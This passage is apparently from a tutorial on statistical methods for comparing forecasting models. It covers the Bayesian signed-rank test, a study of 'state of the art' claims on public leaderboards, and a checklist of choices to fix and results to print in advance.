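Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, simulated forecasters who switch from a simple model to a more complex one only if a test finds it significantly better. For many of the simulated processes, adding the test did not improve the forecasts. A 5% significance threshold favours keeping the simple model even when the evidence leans towards the complex one. A shop that can run either of two methods at the same cost should use the one with the lower expected error. A test is more useful when switching is expensive, or when a researcher wants to tell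 others that a model is better.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

A Bayesian version of the signed-rank test gives the probabilities that one model is better than another, worse, or practically equivalent. *Time for a change* argues that researchers want to know these probabilities. The evaluator first chooses a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, the paper uses differences in accuracy of less than 1%.

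*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) describes the calculation. A computer gives the observed differences random weights that add up to 1, with a small extra weight for an imaginary prior observation, usually zero. It then totals the weight of the pairs of differences whose average falls below the region, inside it and above it, keeping the three totals separate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the probability that the model is better is the share of repetitions in which the total above the region is the largest.

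For the ten products, an evaluator might decide that a difference of up to 0.01 in NRMSE doesn't matter. With equal weights, and each pair of different products counted twice, 90% of the pairs favour the model, 6% fall within that range and 4% favour the baseline. Random weights rarely change which of these shares is largest, so the probability that the model is better is above 99%.

Unlike the ordinary test, this method can show that two models are practically the same. It also doesn't assume symmetric differences, although it still needs independent series. The main difficulty for forecasters is choosing the region. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) warns that the 1% limit applies only to accuracy and that other measures need different limits. A retailer, for example, could set the limit at the smallest reduction in error that would pay for the new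 software. The same paper also describes the test as problematic for comparing many methods.

### Claims of state-of-the-art results

Weak reporting is common even where tests are easy to run. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper for a major machine-learning conference, examines claims that a model is "state of the art", which often appear in more than 30% of abstracts at leading AI conferences. Usually the only evidence for these claims is that the model has the best average score.

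Oh compared more than 1,000 pairs of top models from ten public leaderboards. For each pair, he checked whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the data sets, had Cohen's *d* above 0.2, and kept its lead without the 20% of data sets most favourable to it. The table shows five of the leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Data sets | Pairs with a signed-rank p-value below 0.05 | Pairs failing at least one check |
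|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU, language models | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| Open ASR, speech recognition | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| TabArena, two-class problems | 30 | 44% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, forecasting, absolute error | 72 | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, forecasting, squared error | 72 | 65% | 75% |

Forecasting had the highest failure rate of all the fields, and using squared error raised it further, because a few data sets with very large errors can dominate the average. The last row also shows that pairs with a significant difference often fail a check. Of 91 pairs, 59 differed significantly and 68 failed a check, so at least 36 did both. In some of these, the signed-rank test may have favoured the model with the worse average, as in the earlier example of 18 small gains and two large losses. Removing those two losses reverses the order of the averages.

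The failure rates partly reflect Oh's method. A pair fails if it misses any one of three thresholds, and neighbours at the top of a leaderboard are often almost equally good. On HELM MMLU the rate fell as he included weaker models, which supports this explanation. Oh asks only that authors describe what they found, not that a model pass all three checks. For a narrow leader, "lowest average error on this benchmark" is accurate, and he recommends printing win rates and effect sizes beside it. In response to the objection that more data sets would solve the problem, he drew subsets of the 57 in HELM MMLU and found about the same failure rate with 7 as with all 57.

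### What to fix in advance and what to print

Most of the choices in this kind of comparison can change the result, so the evaluator should write them down before computing any test errors:

- the main baseline, including its season length and how often it receives new data
- the error measure and the divisor, with the formula and the period that supplies it
- the unit of analysis, which is one series or one group of related series, and how to combine origins and horizons within it
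- the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how it treats zeros
- the full list of models to compare with the baseline, and the correction for multiple tests
- the smallest improvement that would matter in practice

The evaluator should then print the results for every series, or at least make them available, since readers can compute any other summary from them. For the ten products, the main table could look like this:

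| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Series | 10, with no ties or zeros |
| Average NRMSE | Baseline 0.454, model 0.382 |
| Wins for the model | 8 of 10 |
| Median relative RMSE | 0.82 |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 0.07 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.12) |
| Exact two-sided signed-rank test | *W*⁻ = 3, *p* = 0.0098 |
| Model's worst result | Error 11% above the baseline's (product H) |
| Sum of RMSEs in units | Baseline 620, model 648 |

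The last row goes against all the averages above it because the two products on which the model does worse than the baseline are the best sellers. A company could use the model for the other eight products and keep the baseline for those two, though it should check that rule on new data first.
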